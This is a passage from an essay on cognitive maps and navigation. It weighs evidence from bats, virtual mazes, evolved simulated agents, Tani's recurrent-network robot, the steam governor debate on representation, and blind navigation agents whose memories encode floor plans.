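Vistas and transitions, or segments and shifts, explain how an animal follows a route it has learned. The bats had learned no route from the crater, so a defender of the ecological account has to find something else that was familiar, most obviously a distant landmark. A bat that climbs high enough may see a hill or the lights of a town that it knows from the other side, fly towards it and pick up its usual route there. This is Bennett's familiar-landmark explanation on a much larger scale. If it is right, the bat will first head for the landmark, whereas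 a bat with a map should head for its goal as soon as it has its bearings. The two predictions differ only if the landmark lies well off the direct line home.

Alternatively, the bats may have used a gradient, a quantity that changes steadily over long distances, such as the strength of the Earth's magnetic field or the concentration of a smell. Suppose a bat has learned that the field gets stronger towards the north. If it finds the field weaker than at home, it should fly north to get home, even from a place it has never visited. A second gradient running in another direction would guide it east or west. Van Woerkum mentions gradients as a leading explanation of how displaced animals get home, and adds that researchers disagree about whether gradients are enough for a cognitive map.

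This explanation does not help the case against maps much. The two readings at the cave are in effect the cave's coordinates, and the two readings at each feeding site are that site's coordinates. A bat that remembers these pairs and compares them with its present readings does much the same as Cruse and Wehner's ant, whose stored vectors form a small map in the loose sense. The bat has one advantage over the ant, because it can read its present position from its surroundings and needn't have kept track of its journey in the bag.

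In *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, Bouchekioua and Blaisdell (2021) accept that animals take such new routes but don't infer a map. They knew of only three studies that had successfully prevented animals from using path integration, and all three found clear evidence of new routes. They agree that traditional associative learning can't explain this, but argue that path integration combined with higher-order associative learning can. In higher-order learning, an animal connects two things that never occurred together because each occurred with a third. Even new routes in well-controlled studies therefore have a worked-out explanation other than a cognitive map, although connecting places through what they have in common may itself count as relating them.

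### Mazes that could not exist

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points joined by links. As a form of spatial knowledge, it is intermediate between a memorised route and an accurate map. The points are places and the links are ways of getting from one to another, as on a railway diagram. A labelled graph also gives each link a rough length, and may give a rough angle where two links meet. The lengths and angles don't have to fit together on a single flat plan.

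William Warren and colleagues used virtual mazes with "wormholes" to test whether people remember a maze as a graph or as a plan. A wormhole seems like an ordinary part of the maze to the walker, but it leads to a place that it couldn't lead to in a real building. In an invented example, straight corridors join three places, with 10 paces from A to B, 10 from B to C, and 30 from A directly to C. No flat plan can show all three lengths, because A and C can be at most 20 paces apart on it. Someone who forces the maze onto a plan has to get at least one length wrong, and may then choose the wrong route. Someone with a labelled graph can store all three lengths and will correctly go from A to C by way of B.

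Glennerster (2025), in *Navigating image space*, describes a related experiment he ran with Alexander Muryy. The layout of their virtual maze changed whenever the participant entered certain regions. Participants could still plan a successful route to a target, but their errors in pointing to targets reached 180 degrees. Glennerster argues that if they had used one map for both tasks, they should not have been good at one and very bad at the other. Warren and colleagues also found that performance depended on the task. Glennerster concludes that people have a range of representations and use the simplest one that works for the task.

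The impossible mazes show that people can get about without a consistent plan, but people may still form one in an ordinary building and give it up only in a maze where no plan could be right. Govoni and Romanczuk (2024), in *Fundamental vision-based navigation algorithms*, summarise Warren's case as including other evidence besides the wormholes, namely consistent errors when people estimate directions or combine routes, and systematic biases from local features. People with an accurate plan should not make such errors.

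A labelled graph can support more than memorised routes. According to an abstract on the symposium pages of the Company of Biologists, it can explain why people choose shorter routes, find new detours and take approximate shortcuts. A walker who knows that a path runs 100 paces and then turns roughly left for another 100 can estimate the direction from start to end, but only as accurately as those labels allow. According to the same abstract, this view still has to account for behaviour that other researchers attribute to coordinate frames centred on the observer or on the world.

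A labelled graph is still a representation, and a cognitive map in the loose sense, because it relates places to one another, stays the same wherever the traveller is, and can have wrong labels. The wormhole experiments are therefore evidence against the accurate Euclidean map that O'Keefe and Nadel proposed, but they don't support the view that people navigate without representing places.

### Agents that see only walls

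The ecological account is easier to test in a system so small that researchers know all the information available to it. Govoni and Romanczuk simulated agents that move in a square arena with four distinguishable walls and have to find a patch of food they can't see. Every trial starts from a random position and direction, so no fixed series of movements will work. The task imitates the Morris water maze, in which a rat or mouse swims in cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden below the surface. An animal that finds the platform from any starting point must be using cues outside its own body, and many researchers take this as a sign of a world-centred representation.

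An agent sees along eight rays spread across a 144-degree field of view. In the basic version, each ray registers which wall it hits but not how far away the wall is. A small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, condenses the eight readings, and an even smaller network turns the result into a single number that sets how sharply the agent turns. The agent slows down on sharper turns. The network keeps no memory of earlier views, so the same view always produces the same movement.

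Govoni and Romanczuk found the connection weights by artificial evolution. In each of 1,000 generations, their procedure tried 50 variants of the weights and scored each one by the time it took to reach the food, plus any distance left at the end. It then moved the next generation closer to the variants that had done well. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each setting. Three strategies emerged, along with some hybrids.

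"Indirect sequential" agents move in long straight lines and make sharp turns, often close to right angles. They may travel at right angles to the food's direction, or double back, before they reach it. Their turns fall on curves that extend from two neighbouring corners of the arena. At any point on such a curve, an agent facing the right way sees the two corners line up with two of its rays at the same moment, and this view triggers the turn. The agent can't tell from the view where on the curve it is, but it doesn't need to, because the next straight run takes it to another curve or to the food. Govoni and Romanczuk find no accessible representation of the food's location in these agents.

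"Biased diffusive" agents turn constantly. They turn faster while facing away from the food and more slowly while facing towards it, so they drift towards it in loops. Sperm cells approach an egg in a similar way, bending their path more or less as the concentration of a chemical changes.

When the researchers also let the rays measure distance, "direct pathing" appeared, in which agents usually find the correct heading almost at once and go nearly straight to the food.

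Indirect sequential agents often lose their way when there is a little noise in the direction they look, because a turn in the wrong place spoils the rest of the route. The spinning agents cope well with the same noise because they keep sampling the whole arena, but they circle the food more widely. Evolution produced the straight-line strategy more often with eight rays and the spinning one more often with more rays, while average performance stayed about the same. Direct pathing is faster than either but needs distance information, and as the researchers weakened that information, evolution produced the other two strategies instead. Some direct agents also get trapped in corners. The nearby walls make the agent turn as sharply as it can, but its next view is still of the corner, so it keeps turning.

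Changes to the arena should cause more trouble than noise. Govoni and Romanczuk moved one corner of the square and found that the curves on which the agents turn stretched and shifted with it. They report the effect on the curves, not how often the agents then missed the food. But a route that depends on those curves can lead to the old location only if the shifts happen to cancel out. Moving the food would certainly defeat all three strategies, because its location is fixed in the weights and an agent can't change its weights during its lifetime. For the same reason, exploring the arena without food would leave an agent unchanged, so these agents can't even take a latent-learning test. A new wall across the usual path would also be a severe problem, because the agents can't remember that they have just failed to get past it.

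So an agent can find a hidden goal from any starting point using only a rule that turns each view into a movement. This supports one of Gibson's claims, that the view of a structured place can carry enough information to guide a traveller all the way. It also weakens any argument that an animal must have a map because it succeeds in the water maze. Govoni and Romanczuk note that real rodents' paths in the water maze resemble all three strategies. Some animals swim the wrong way and then turn sharply, while others loop towards the platform, which researchers have sometimes dismissed as "nonsense movements". The similar paths suggest that rodents may use these strategies too, but don't establish it.

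Govoni and Romanczuk say that the direct agents use a spatial map to estimate distances. But the simulation gives the agents these distances through their rays, in place of whatever memory or inference a real animal would need. An agent that is given its distances to two adjoining walls already has its coordinates, and the evolved weights only have to convert these into a turn.

### Travelling through a space of images

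Glennerster extends navigation by views to larger and more varied places. In his proposal, the traveller tries to change its current image into the image it wants, without calculating its position in the world. Artificial agents can be rewarded for reaching a target image without any attempt to build a three-dimensional map. Muryy, Narayanaswamy and colleagues think such agents may be a better model of the brain than the coordinate frames neuroscientists usually postulate.

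The proposal starts from the fact that nearly all animals keep their gaze on one object for a moment as they move, then shift it to another. While someone looks at a tree, each position they could stand in gives a slightly different image of it. Glennerster pictures all these images as a surface on which neighbouring points are images from neighbouring positions. Walking moves the traveller across the surface, and looking at a new object moves them to a different surface. Such a traveller needs to know which object is in view and how its image changes as they move. Some neurons in the visual system respond to the object's identity, and others to the change in its image.

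To connect the surfaces, Glennerster uses the fact that near things shift more than distant ones. If someone steps one metre to the side, a picnic table two metres away shifts by about 27 degrees, a tree 50 metres away by about one degree, and a mountain ten kilometres away by less than a hundredth of a degree. The angles between distant mountains therefore identify a large region, the trees narrow it down, and the table fixes the exact spot, like the country, town and house in a postal address. Glennerster admits that the coarsest level is "in some sense" a world-based frame, because it hardly changes as the traveller moves.

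Glennerster's most vivid evidence comes from his own commute. Two lifts at Reading station open onto a bridge in opposite directions, and the views from them are almost identical. For a long time, he took the wrong turn about half the time unless he concentrated hard. He considers it inescapable that he was not simply using a map, since a map would have worked whether or not the two views looked alike. But a passenger with a perfect map of the station would make the same mistake if he had lost track of which way he was facing and tried to work it out from the view. Glennerster's mistakes therefore show that what he saw determined which way he turned, but not what he had stored in memory.

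Glennerster expects defenders of maps to struggle to find a task that his approach can't handle. Predicting the view from the far side of an unfamiliar room seems to require a model of the room, but people are very bad at it, and a neural network trained on many similar rooms can do it from two views. He says the network does this without building a three-dimensional map. However, it could have learned something like one in training, even if its designers didn't give it one.

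Whether the space of images is a cognitive map depends on what the traveller stores. Glennerster describes it either as a policy, a list of which action to take in each situation, or as a graph, in which actions link one image to another, and he treats the two as closely related. But a policy for reaching one goal gives the next move from each view without including where that move leads. Govoni and Romanczuk's agents have a policy of this kind, which is no more a map than Hull's string of habits. A graph also records which image each action produces, so a traveller who has one can plan a route to a new goal before setting off, or find another way when a link fails. If the graph's images stand for places, it is a cognitive map in the loose sense, although it has no coordinates.

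Glennerster goes further and argues that a traveller can keep adding lengths and angles to the graph until it supports every task that a map does. Warren and his colleague Elizabeth Chrastil treat knowledge of the overall layout as separate from labelled graphs, while Glennerster treats it as an extreme case of a labelled graph. No navigation test could distinguish a graph that accurate from a map, so his proposal makes distinctive predictions only when the graph is still crude. People should then confuse places that look alike and give answers to different questions that don't fit on one plan, as they did in the impossible mazes.

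To use a map centred on the world, the brain has to convert each new view into world coordinates as the traveller moves, and Glennerster points out that nobody has described in detail how neurons would do this. A system that chooses actions directly from images avoids the conversion but has to store responses to an enormous number of situations. Glennerster suggests that it could recognise a few objects along the way and use one general method for moving relative to any of them. If that works, the system would not need to store every possible image.

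## Entrainment between a robot and its surroundings

Unlike the simulated agents in the walled arena, a robot in an ordinary building needs some memory of earlier views, because two corners often look the same. In the 1990s Jun Tani, a researcher at Sony in Tokyo, gave a robot a small network whose memory synchronized with its surroundings as it travelled. This is entrainment, in which one system's dynamics lock to those of another that drives it or is coupled to it. Some philosophers think that an agent locked to its surroundings does not need to represent them. Tani's robot is a good test of that view, because he explains its success by entrainment and also credits it with an internal model.

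### How one system locks to another

The textbook case is an oscillator that follows another oscillator. Let φ be the angle by which the follower lags behind, Δω the difference between their natural speeds, and K the strength of the coupling. Then

dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

The speed difference increases the lag, and the coupling reduces it. Suppose that Δω = 0.5 and K = 1. When the lag is zero, the coupling has no effect, so the lag grows at a rate of 0.5. At 30 degrees, sin φ is 0.5, so the two terms cancel, the lag stops changing and the two oscillators run at the same speed. If something pushes the lag to 40 degrees, the coupling is stronger than the speed difference and the lag shrinks back to 30 degrees.

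Since sin φ can't exceed 1, the coupling can cancel the speed difference only if |Δω| ≤ K. With Δω = 1.25, the lag keeps growing, slowly near 90 degrees, where the coupling has its greatest effect, and faster through the rest of the circle. The follower falls a full turn behind about every 8.4 units of time.

Some models of walking rely on this kind of locking. *General Principles of Neurorobotic Models Employing Entrainment and Chaos Control* (Harvey, 2019) describes one in which a rhythm-generating circuit moves the legs, and signals from the legs synchronize the circuit's rhythm with the body's movement. This produces a steady gait that survives small disturbances, without anyone programming the position of each limb at each moment.

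A system can also lock to an input that has no rhythm. Take a single unit that keeps half of its previous state at each step and adds the new input s:

x(t + 1) = 0.5 x(t) + s(t)

Start one copy of the unit at 0 and another at 1, and give both the same inputs. The inputs cancel out of the difference between the copies, which halves at every step. After ten steps it is 1/1024, or just under 0.001. Wherever the unit started, its state ends up as

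x(t) = s(t − 1) + 0.5 s(t − 2) + 0.25 s(t − 3) + …

The unit's state now depends only on the history of its input. If each input is either 0 or 1, an observer can work out that history from the state. For example, any value between 1.25 and 1.5 means that the last three inputs, starting with the latest, were 1, 0 and 1. The unit also recovers from disturbances, since their effects fade as quickly as the effect of its starting state.

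### Tani's robot

*Model-Based Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation from the Dynamical Systems Perspective* (Tani, 1996) used a wheeled robot called YAMABICO. Its laser range finder measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 24 directions across a 160-degree arc in front of it. The robot had no compass, no predefined landmarks and no access to its position in the room.

A fixed program did most of the steering by heading for the most open space in view. When a new opening appeared, the robot had to choose between keeping going (0) and turning into the opening (1). At a dead end it turned round. This reduced a journey to a string of 0s and 1s, and only these choices involved the network.

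The network was recurrent, which means that some of its output at one step became part of its input at the next. At each branching point it received the range readings, compressed into three numbers, the distance travelled since the last branching point and the decision just taken. It also received the values of four "context" units, which it had computed at the previous branching point. Its task was to predict what the robot would sense at the next one. In symbols, with p for the sensory input, x for the decision and c for the context:

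next context = f(p, x, c)
predicted next input = g(p, x, c)

The context units were the network's only memory. Without them it could not have told apart two branching points that looked alike.

The robot collected training data by wandering and making every decision at random. Tani then trained the network until it could predict the recorded journeys. He repeated this with more data each time, and tested each network on ten new journeys from arbitrary starting places. He counted the robot as "situated" once its predictions were nearly right at two branching points in a row.

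| Steps in the training data | Average steps to become situated | Mean squared error when predicting ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 19.4 | 0.131 |
| 102 | 9.6 | 0.072 |
| 193 | 5.2 | 0.009 |

At the start of each test journey the context units had random values, so the robot's first predictions were wrong. They became correct as it travelled, much as a run of inputs corrects the unit that starts in the wrong state. To show that the same process handles disturbances, Tani put an extra obstacle in the robot's way. Its predictions failed after the second branching point. He removed the obstacle as the robot passed the fourth, and the predictions were right again by the time it had passed the sixth.

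Tani explains the recovery using attractors, which are sets of states that a system moves towards and then stays in. The robot's surroundings have one, since the robot ends up circulating among the same branching points wherever it starts. To find out whether the network had one too, Tani disconnected it from the sensors and let it run on its own predictions for 2,000 steps with random decisions. The context units always settled into the same pattern, whatever their starting values. When the network receives real input, it synchronizes with the surroundings, and their combined state stays within a shared attractor.

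Tani (2003), in *Symbols and Dynamics in Embodied Cognition*, returned to the same data and found that the pattern consists of short segments, one for each branching point. Two transitions lead out of each segment, one for each possible decision. The exact position within a segment depends on how the robot got there. Journeys that share their recent decisions end closer together than those that don't, as with the unit whose state lists its past inputs.

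The influence in these tests ran mostly one way. The robot followed decisions that the network hadn't made, so the surroundings drove the network, but the network's predictions didn't affect where the robot went. This is closer to the driven unit than to two systems that influence each other.

### Planning with the sensors disconnected

Once the robot was situated, it could stop and predict several steps ahead. The network used each prediction as its next sensory input. In one test, Tani gave the network the decision sequence 1100111. It predicted that after seven steps the robot would sense the same things as at the start, and its context units returned to nearly their starting values. The robot then carried out the decisions and drove a figure of eight back to where it had started.

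Tani specified the robot's goal as the sensory input it would receive there. The planner gave each string of up to 15 decisions a score, which rose with the mismatch between the predicted final input and the goal and with the predicted distance. It then adjusted the string to lower the score, with regular disturbances to keep it from settling on a poor plan. For one goal, a dead end, it produced four plans. The plans 101 and 00 led there by nearly the best route, 01010 included a pointless loop, and 110 took the robot to the wrong place, which looked much like the goal.

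The robot can therefore pass a latent-learning test, because it explored without any reward or goal and could afterwards head for a place that nobody had singled out during exploration. It hasn't passed a detour test. Tani removed the extra obstacle before the robot recovered, and he didn't ask it to reach anything while the obstacle was there. If he had left the obstacle in place, the network would have kept predicting the old layout until he retrained it, because it learned between journeys. The plans don't include shortcuts either, because they only combine stretches of the kind the robot had travelled while wandering.

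Tani says repeatedly that the network holds an internal model of the workspace, and in the later article he calls the research "mobile robot learning of cognitive maps". The description fits, because the network's weights encode which branching point follows which after each decision, and roughly how far apart they are. This information stays the same wherever the robot is, and only the context units change as it moves. It is a cognitive map in the loose sense, with connections and distances but no coordinates.

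In the same article Tani says that inside the robot "there are no descriptions or symbols". He contrasts his network with an explicit list of landmarks and transitions, which stops working if the robot misreads a landmark and finds no matching entry. The network has no separate part that reads a list, because storing the transitions and running through them are the same process. In a footnote he grants that a program with a list could estimate its most likely position after a mistake, but he thinks this would only move the problem elsewhere. His argument is against a map written in symbols, and is compatible with the robot having a map in some other form.

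An earlier experiment with the same robot shows what entrainment can do without planning. In *A Dynamical Systems Approach for a Learnable Autonomous Robot*, Tani and Fukumura trained a recurrent network to output the next decision directly. A trainer guided the robot from ten starting places into a repeating route, a figure of eight followed by a single loop. Both parts passed through the same branching point, where the correct turn depended on what the robot had just done. The noisy sensor readings there did not indicate which way to turn, but the network's context units had clearly different values in the two cases.

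From any starting place, this robot eventually joined the route, and it found its way back when noise pushed it off course. Here the influence did run both ways, since the network's decisions determined what the robot sensed next. But the network had learned only what to do, not to predict where each decision would lead, so it could not have planned a journey to a new goal. In more cluttered surroundings, the robot often missed branching points and could not always keep to the route.

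### The argument from the steam governor

The best-known argument that coupling makes representation unnecessary uses the example of a steam engine. The philosopher Tim van Gelder put it forward in the 1990s, and Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, sets it out in detail and defends it. A steam engine has to turn its flywheel at a constant speed while the load and boiler pressure vary. An engineer might build a device that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the throttle valve, and moves it. This device uses representations of the speed and the adjustment.

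James Watt's governor controls the speed of a steam engine with a spindle and two hinged arms that carry metal balls. The engine's flywheel turns the spindle. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. The governor does not first measure the speed and then calculate an adjustment. According to van Gelder, it controls the speed without representing it.

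The obvious objection is that the angle of the arms represents the speed. Van Gelder replies that the angle and the speed correspond only when the engine is running steadily, while the governor does its real work when it isn't. Basic mechanics bears him out on the facts. At a steady spindle speed Ω, arms of length l settle at the angle θ from the vertical for which

cos θ = g / (l Ω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For half-metre arms, that is about 38 degrees at 5 radians per second and 57 degrees at 6. If the load suddenly drops and the spindle speeds up from 5 to 6, the arms are for a moment still near 38 degrees.

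Van Gelder also points out that the angle of the arms both affects the engine's speed and is affected by it. Wheeler calls this relation dynamical coupling. The engine's speed is a parameter in the equation for the arms, and the valve setting, which depends on the arms, is a parameter in the equation for the engine. Van Gelder thinks "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe this. If minds are coupled to their surroundings in a similar way, perhaps representation is the wrong concept for them too.

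Others have applied the idea to living things. Randall Beer, whose work on simulated insects influenced Tani, analyses an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems. The philosophers Jelle Bruineberg and Erik Rietveld argue that a brain doesn't have to model the world as a scientist would if its dynamics keep the animal well adjusted to the opportunities for action around it. Harvey combines this approach with Gibson's idea that animals perceive the world directly. He recommends that researchers stop calling the movement patterns stored in robots "representations" and treat them as landscapes through which the activity of brain, body and environment flows.

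William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the governor does contain a representation. On his account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing that a user relies on to do its job. The angle of the governor's arms carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve mechanism uses that information. Van Gelder had remarked that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel answers that they don't need the word, because their explanation already depends on the angle standing in for the speed. Someone who didn't know that the arms rise with the speed would not understand why closing the valve when they rise keeps the engine steady.

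Bechtel's account also allows for the mismatch while the speed is changing. He follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in holding that a state's function matters more than how often it is accurate. A radiation alarm that only ever gave false alarms would still represent radiation leaks. By that standard, arms that lag behind a sudden change in speed are briefly wrong, but they can still represent it. The circular causation is not much of an obstacle either. When a driver keeps to the limit by watching the speedometer, the reading is both an effect and a cause of the car's speed, and it still indicates that speed.

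Bechtel seems to have the stronger argument here, but it relies on a very undemanding concept of representation. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020), which analyses the governor using a theory of the brain as a predictor, accepts that the device does not "read" the engine's speed to compute "offline" what to do next. A governor cut off from its engine can't do anything useful. Even if the angle of its arms counts as a representation, it represents only something that is acting on the governor at that moment. Tolman credited his rats with much more, namely representing food that was still several turns away.

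### What an internal representation has to do

The dispute involves four criteria that are easy to confuse. A state may carry information about something outside the system. Another part of the system may use the state because it carries that information. The state may be wrong, meaning that it leads the system to behave as if things were different from how they are. And the state may keep functioning when the thing it stands for provides no input.

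Van Gelder's opponents usually rely on the first three conditions. The last comes from the idea, which he shares with Bechtel, that a representation stands in for something, and a stand-in is most useful when the real thing isn't available. The definition of an internal representation used so far in this discussion of maps requires the first three conditions but doesn't mention the last, though any map that an animal consults before setting off must also meet it.

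| State | Carries information | Used by the system | Can be wrong | Works without the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driven unit's value | Yes, about past inputs | No | No | No |
| The governor's arm angle | Yes, about engine speed | Yes, by the valve | Yes, on Bechtel's account | No |
| Context units of the route-following robot | Yes, about which part of the route comes next | Yes, to choose a turn | Yes, after noise | Partly |
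| Context units of the planning robot | Yes, about the present branching point | Yes, to predict and plan | Yes, after noise | Yes |

The route-following robot is rated "partly" because its context units preserve which loop it has just completed after the sensors stop providing that information. But it needs a new view at every branching point to keep going. The planning robot can stop, shut off its sensors and work through fifteen imagined steps. During that time, nothing outside the robot drives the context units from one branching point to the next, so a stored model of the workspace can explain why they go through the right sequence, but coupling to the workspace can't.

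The planning robot also comes close to meeting Miłkowski's stricter requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors. It compares each prediction with what it then senses and starts planning only when the two have agreed twice in a row. But this check could not have helped much when the plan 110 led to the wrong dead end, because the place looked about as the network had predicted.

A defender of van Gelder can correctly say that the planning robot is still only a dynamical system moving along an attractor, but the same is true of a pocket calculator, so this description doesn't rule out representations. Bechtel separates the question of whether a state stands in for something from the question of what format it has, and thinks that dynamical models do offer something new about format. Tani's network fits this view well. Its "symbols" are regions in a continuous space and can recover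 from disturbances that would stop a list of rules, but they still stand in for branching points. Harvey recommends speaking of landscapes instead of representations, but the stored pattern would still serve the same function under the new name.

None of this refutes the weaker claim that much skilled behaviour needs no such stand-ins. The walking models are plausible examples, because the legs are always there to correct the rhythm. The claim fails for behaviour that depends on working out consequences in advance, and we need experiments to find out whether an animal does that in a particular maze.

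### Why decoding can't settle the dispute

Decoding an agent's position from its internal states doesn't show that the agent navigates by them, because entrainment can easily produce a record of position that the agent never uses. Suppose that a robot goes round a loop of three places, A, B and C. It receives the signal 1 at A and 0 at both B and C, and feeds each signal to the unit that adds its input to half its previous state. After a few laps, the unit's value is always about 1.14 after the signal at A, 0.57 after B and 0.29 after C. An observer can tell from this value where the robot is, although the current signal is the same at B and C. Yet the unit is only a leaky store that nobody designed to represent places, and the robot never uses its value.

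This is a simple case of generalized synchronization. Lu and Bassett (2018), in *Invertible generalized synchronization*, consider an input system with state s that drives a larger system with state x. If the larger system forgets its starting point, then after a while its state depends only on the state of the input system:

x(t) = ψ(s(t))

The two states need not look alike, which is why the synchronization is called "generalized". The usual test is the conditional Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two copies of the driven system separate when they receive the same input. A negative value means the copies converge. For the unit, the exponent is the natural logarithm of 0.5, about −0.69.

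Decoding the input system from the driven one depends on ψ being invertible, meaning that different outside states always produce different inside states. ψ is invertible in the loop. If the unit kept nothing of its previous state, its value would be 0 after both B and C, and a decoder could not distinguish them. Lu and Bassett explain that ψ is likely to be invertible if the driven system has many more dimensions than the input.

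The study used a network of 2,000 randomly connected units and drove it with chaotic signals such as the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions never repeat. Only the weights that read the network's output were trained, so the information about the input was in the network before any training. We should therefore expect a decoder to succeed on a large system that its surroundings have been driving for a while. Both those who think the system represents its surroundings and those who think it is merely coupled to them predict this success.

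Removing the input separates the cases. When the signals stop, the unit's value sinks towards zero and no longer corresponds to any place. A second unit has an added rule that supplies the missing signal, 1 if the value is below 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Starting from 0.29, its value goes to 1.14, then 0.57, then back to 0.29, and it repeats this cycle without outside input. While the real signals were arriving, a decoder would have found no difference between the two units.

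Changing the state by hand also distinguishes a unit with the rule from one without it. If an experimenter changes the value from 0.57 to 0.29, the unit with the rule will supply a 1 next, as if the robot were at C and about to reach A. Without the rule, the change affects nothing else and soon fades.

Lu and Bassett did much the same on a larger scale. They trained the read-out to reproduce the input, then fed its output back into the network in place of the input, and the network went on generating the learned pattern. It could learn several patterns and switch between them after a short cue. They call the pattern of states inside the network its "internal representation" of the input from the moment the network locks on. By the criteria above that is too early, since a network can be locked to its input and still be unable to continue without it. Their own analysis treats continuing as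 a further achievement, which requires the learned pattern to be stable when the network runs on its own output. Where it wasn't stable, the network drifted into another pattern.

### Synchronization and mirroring

In *Synchronizing to the Environment*, Crutchfield and Feldman call an agent synchronized once it is certain which state its environment is in. An agent that knows the loop of three places but not where it is starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty, which falls to an average of 0.67 bits after one signal and to zero after two. Something similar happens to Tani's robot in its first few steps. But the agent in this calculation has a correct model of the loop from the start, and by synchronizing it learns only which part of the model applies now. So it is a mistake to treat synchronization as an alternative to having a model.

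An agent synchronized with its surroundings need not contain a copy of them. Predictive processing is a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) reports that several authors in this field argue that a brain that does this well synchronizes with its environment, and that they treat the result as a kind of mirroring between internal and external states. The paper replaces mirroring with a weaker relation, behavioural equivalence. The brain's model and the environment are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the next observation, and still do after any sequence of actions. Their internal structures may be quite different.

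Suppose the loop really has six places, which produce the signals 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A model with only three places predicts every signal correctly. A unit driven by these signals synchronizes as before, but it has the same value at the first and fourth places, so ψ is no longer invertible. The robot therefore can't tell which half of the loop it is in, even though it is as well synchronized as it could be.

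Merging the two halves would be harmless until the robot had to find food that lay in only one of them. An agent can therefore accurately predict everything it has sensed so far and still have a map that merges places it will later need to tell apart. Tani's robot had a milder form of this problem when it planned a route to the wrong dead end, because its goal was a view and two places had nearly the same view.

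The equivalence in the 2025 paper describes agents that have finished learning. The paper doesn't cover how they learn or how they choose their actions. It claims only that an observer could interpret changes in the brain's states as updates to a model, not that the brain contains a model as a separate component. This is a weaker claim than Tani makes for his robot, which used its predictions to choose where to go.

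## Maps found in the memory of blind navigation agents

Tani trained his robot's network to predict what it would sense next, so it is not very surprising that the network developed a model of the workspace. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained a network only to reach goals, without giving it a map or a component designed to hold one, yet they could read a rough floor plan from its memory. If they are right, some systems that engineers call "map-free" have learned to make maps.

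### Finding the way without seeing

In the task, called PointGoal navigation, researchers place a simulated agent in a digital replica of a real house that is new to it and give it a goal, such as a point five metres north and two metres west of the start. At each step the agent moves forward 25 centimetres, turns ten degrees, or stops. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in 2,000 steps or fewer.

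The agents in this study had no camera or sense of touch. Their only sensor gave their exact position and heading relative to the start, so they always had the straight-line direction to the goal, which an ant has to work out by path integration. The sensor did not detect walls, so an agent could detect one only by trying to move forward and ending up somewhere other than expected.

The agent's recurrent network has a memory of 3,072 numbers, which it updates at every step. The researchers cleared this memory before each journey. They trained the network by reinforcement learning for about two billion steps in 483 buildings, with a reward for stopping at the goal and a smaller one for every move that shortened the remaining distance. The simulator measured this distance along a route around the walls, so the training rewards carried information about the layout. In the test houses, the agent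 received no rewards and its connection weights stayed fixed.

Over 1,008 journeys in 18 unfamiliar buildings, the blind agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time. To measure efficiency, the researchers divided the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken, counted failures as zero, and averaged the results. The agent's efficiency was 62.9%. For comparison, they programmed a simple "Bug" algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can continue. They gave it the better direction to turn at each wall. It always reached the goal, but its efficiency was 46%. An agent with a depth camera, which other researchers had trained on more buildings, succeeded 94% of the time with an efficiency of 83%.

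The blind agent also spends most of its time near walls, although its training rewarded speed. It seems to do this because the houses are unfamiliar. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned nearly perfect paths there and never hugged the walls, but it failed every journey in a new house.

The researchers tested how much the agent relies on its memory by rebuilding the memory at each step from only the most recent observations. The agent almost never succeeded with one observation, and its performance improved until it had about 1,000, which correspond to 89 metres of travel. The exact figure is uncertain because the agent never had a shortened memory in training. But agents trained with a limit of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could manage, also did worse than agents with no limit. The sensor supplies the agent's position,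 so the agent can't need all this memory for path integration. More likely, it needs the memory to keep track of where it has hit walls and which ways it has already tried.

### Giving one agent's memory to another

The main experiment is modeled on the one with chimpanzees and hidden food. One agent, the explorer, travels from a start S to a target T. The researchers copy its final memory into another blind agent, the recipient, and send that agent from S to T. The recipient has the same sensor and type of network but its own weights, trained on journeys that began with an explorer's memory. The test house is new to both agents.

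The recipients' efficiency was 85.0%, compared with the explorers' 62.9%. A fairer comparison is with recipients that trained in the same way but began each journey with a blank memory. Compared with these, starting with an explorer's memory raised efficiency by 13 points and success by four. Some of the remaining nine-point efficiency gap arises because the researchers left out journeys on which the explorer had failed, which by itself would raise the explorers' efficiency to about 66%.

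In another control, they moved a network with random weights along the explorer's path and gave the resulting memory to a recipient. This memory helped no more than a blank one, so the trained explorer must have learned to store something useful.

These controls deal with Bennett's three rival explanations better than most animal experiments do. Old habits can't explain the 13 points because the recipient had never been in the house. Familiar sights can't explain them because it couldn't see any landmarks, and path integration can't because the recipients with blank memories had the same position sensor.

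It is less clear whether the explorer's memory contains a layout or only a route with the detours removed. Of 216 journeys examined by hand, 62% included at least one excursion, an out-and-back loop averaging 101 steps. Recipients with the explorer's memory left out more than twice as much of this wandering as recipients with a blank memory. What Tolman called a strip map would be enough for this, if it recorded the successful route without its dead ends.

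The recipients did equally well when they started at T and had to reach S, which suggests that the memory isn't a list of turns to repeat in order, though it could still be a route that the agent can follow in either direction. Wijmans and colleagues also report that recipients crossed space where the explorer had never been, for instance by cutting diagonally across a room. On journeys where the explorer had been less efficient than average, the recipient's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the explorer's path when going from S to T, and 0.55 metres when going from T to S. These distances are one or two steps, and a recipient with a blank memory would also stray from the explorer's path. An agent that has the direction of its goal can cut a corner without having stored what is in the room.

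In a further test, the researchers removed the position sensor and trained recipients to navigate using only the explorer's memory and a record of their own last action. These recipients often completed journeys of up to five metres. The explorer's memory, unlike the arms of a steam governor, therefore holds enough information to guide an agent for a short distance without any input from outside.

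### Reading a floor plan from the memory

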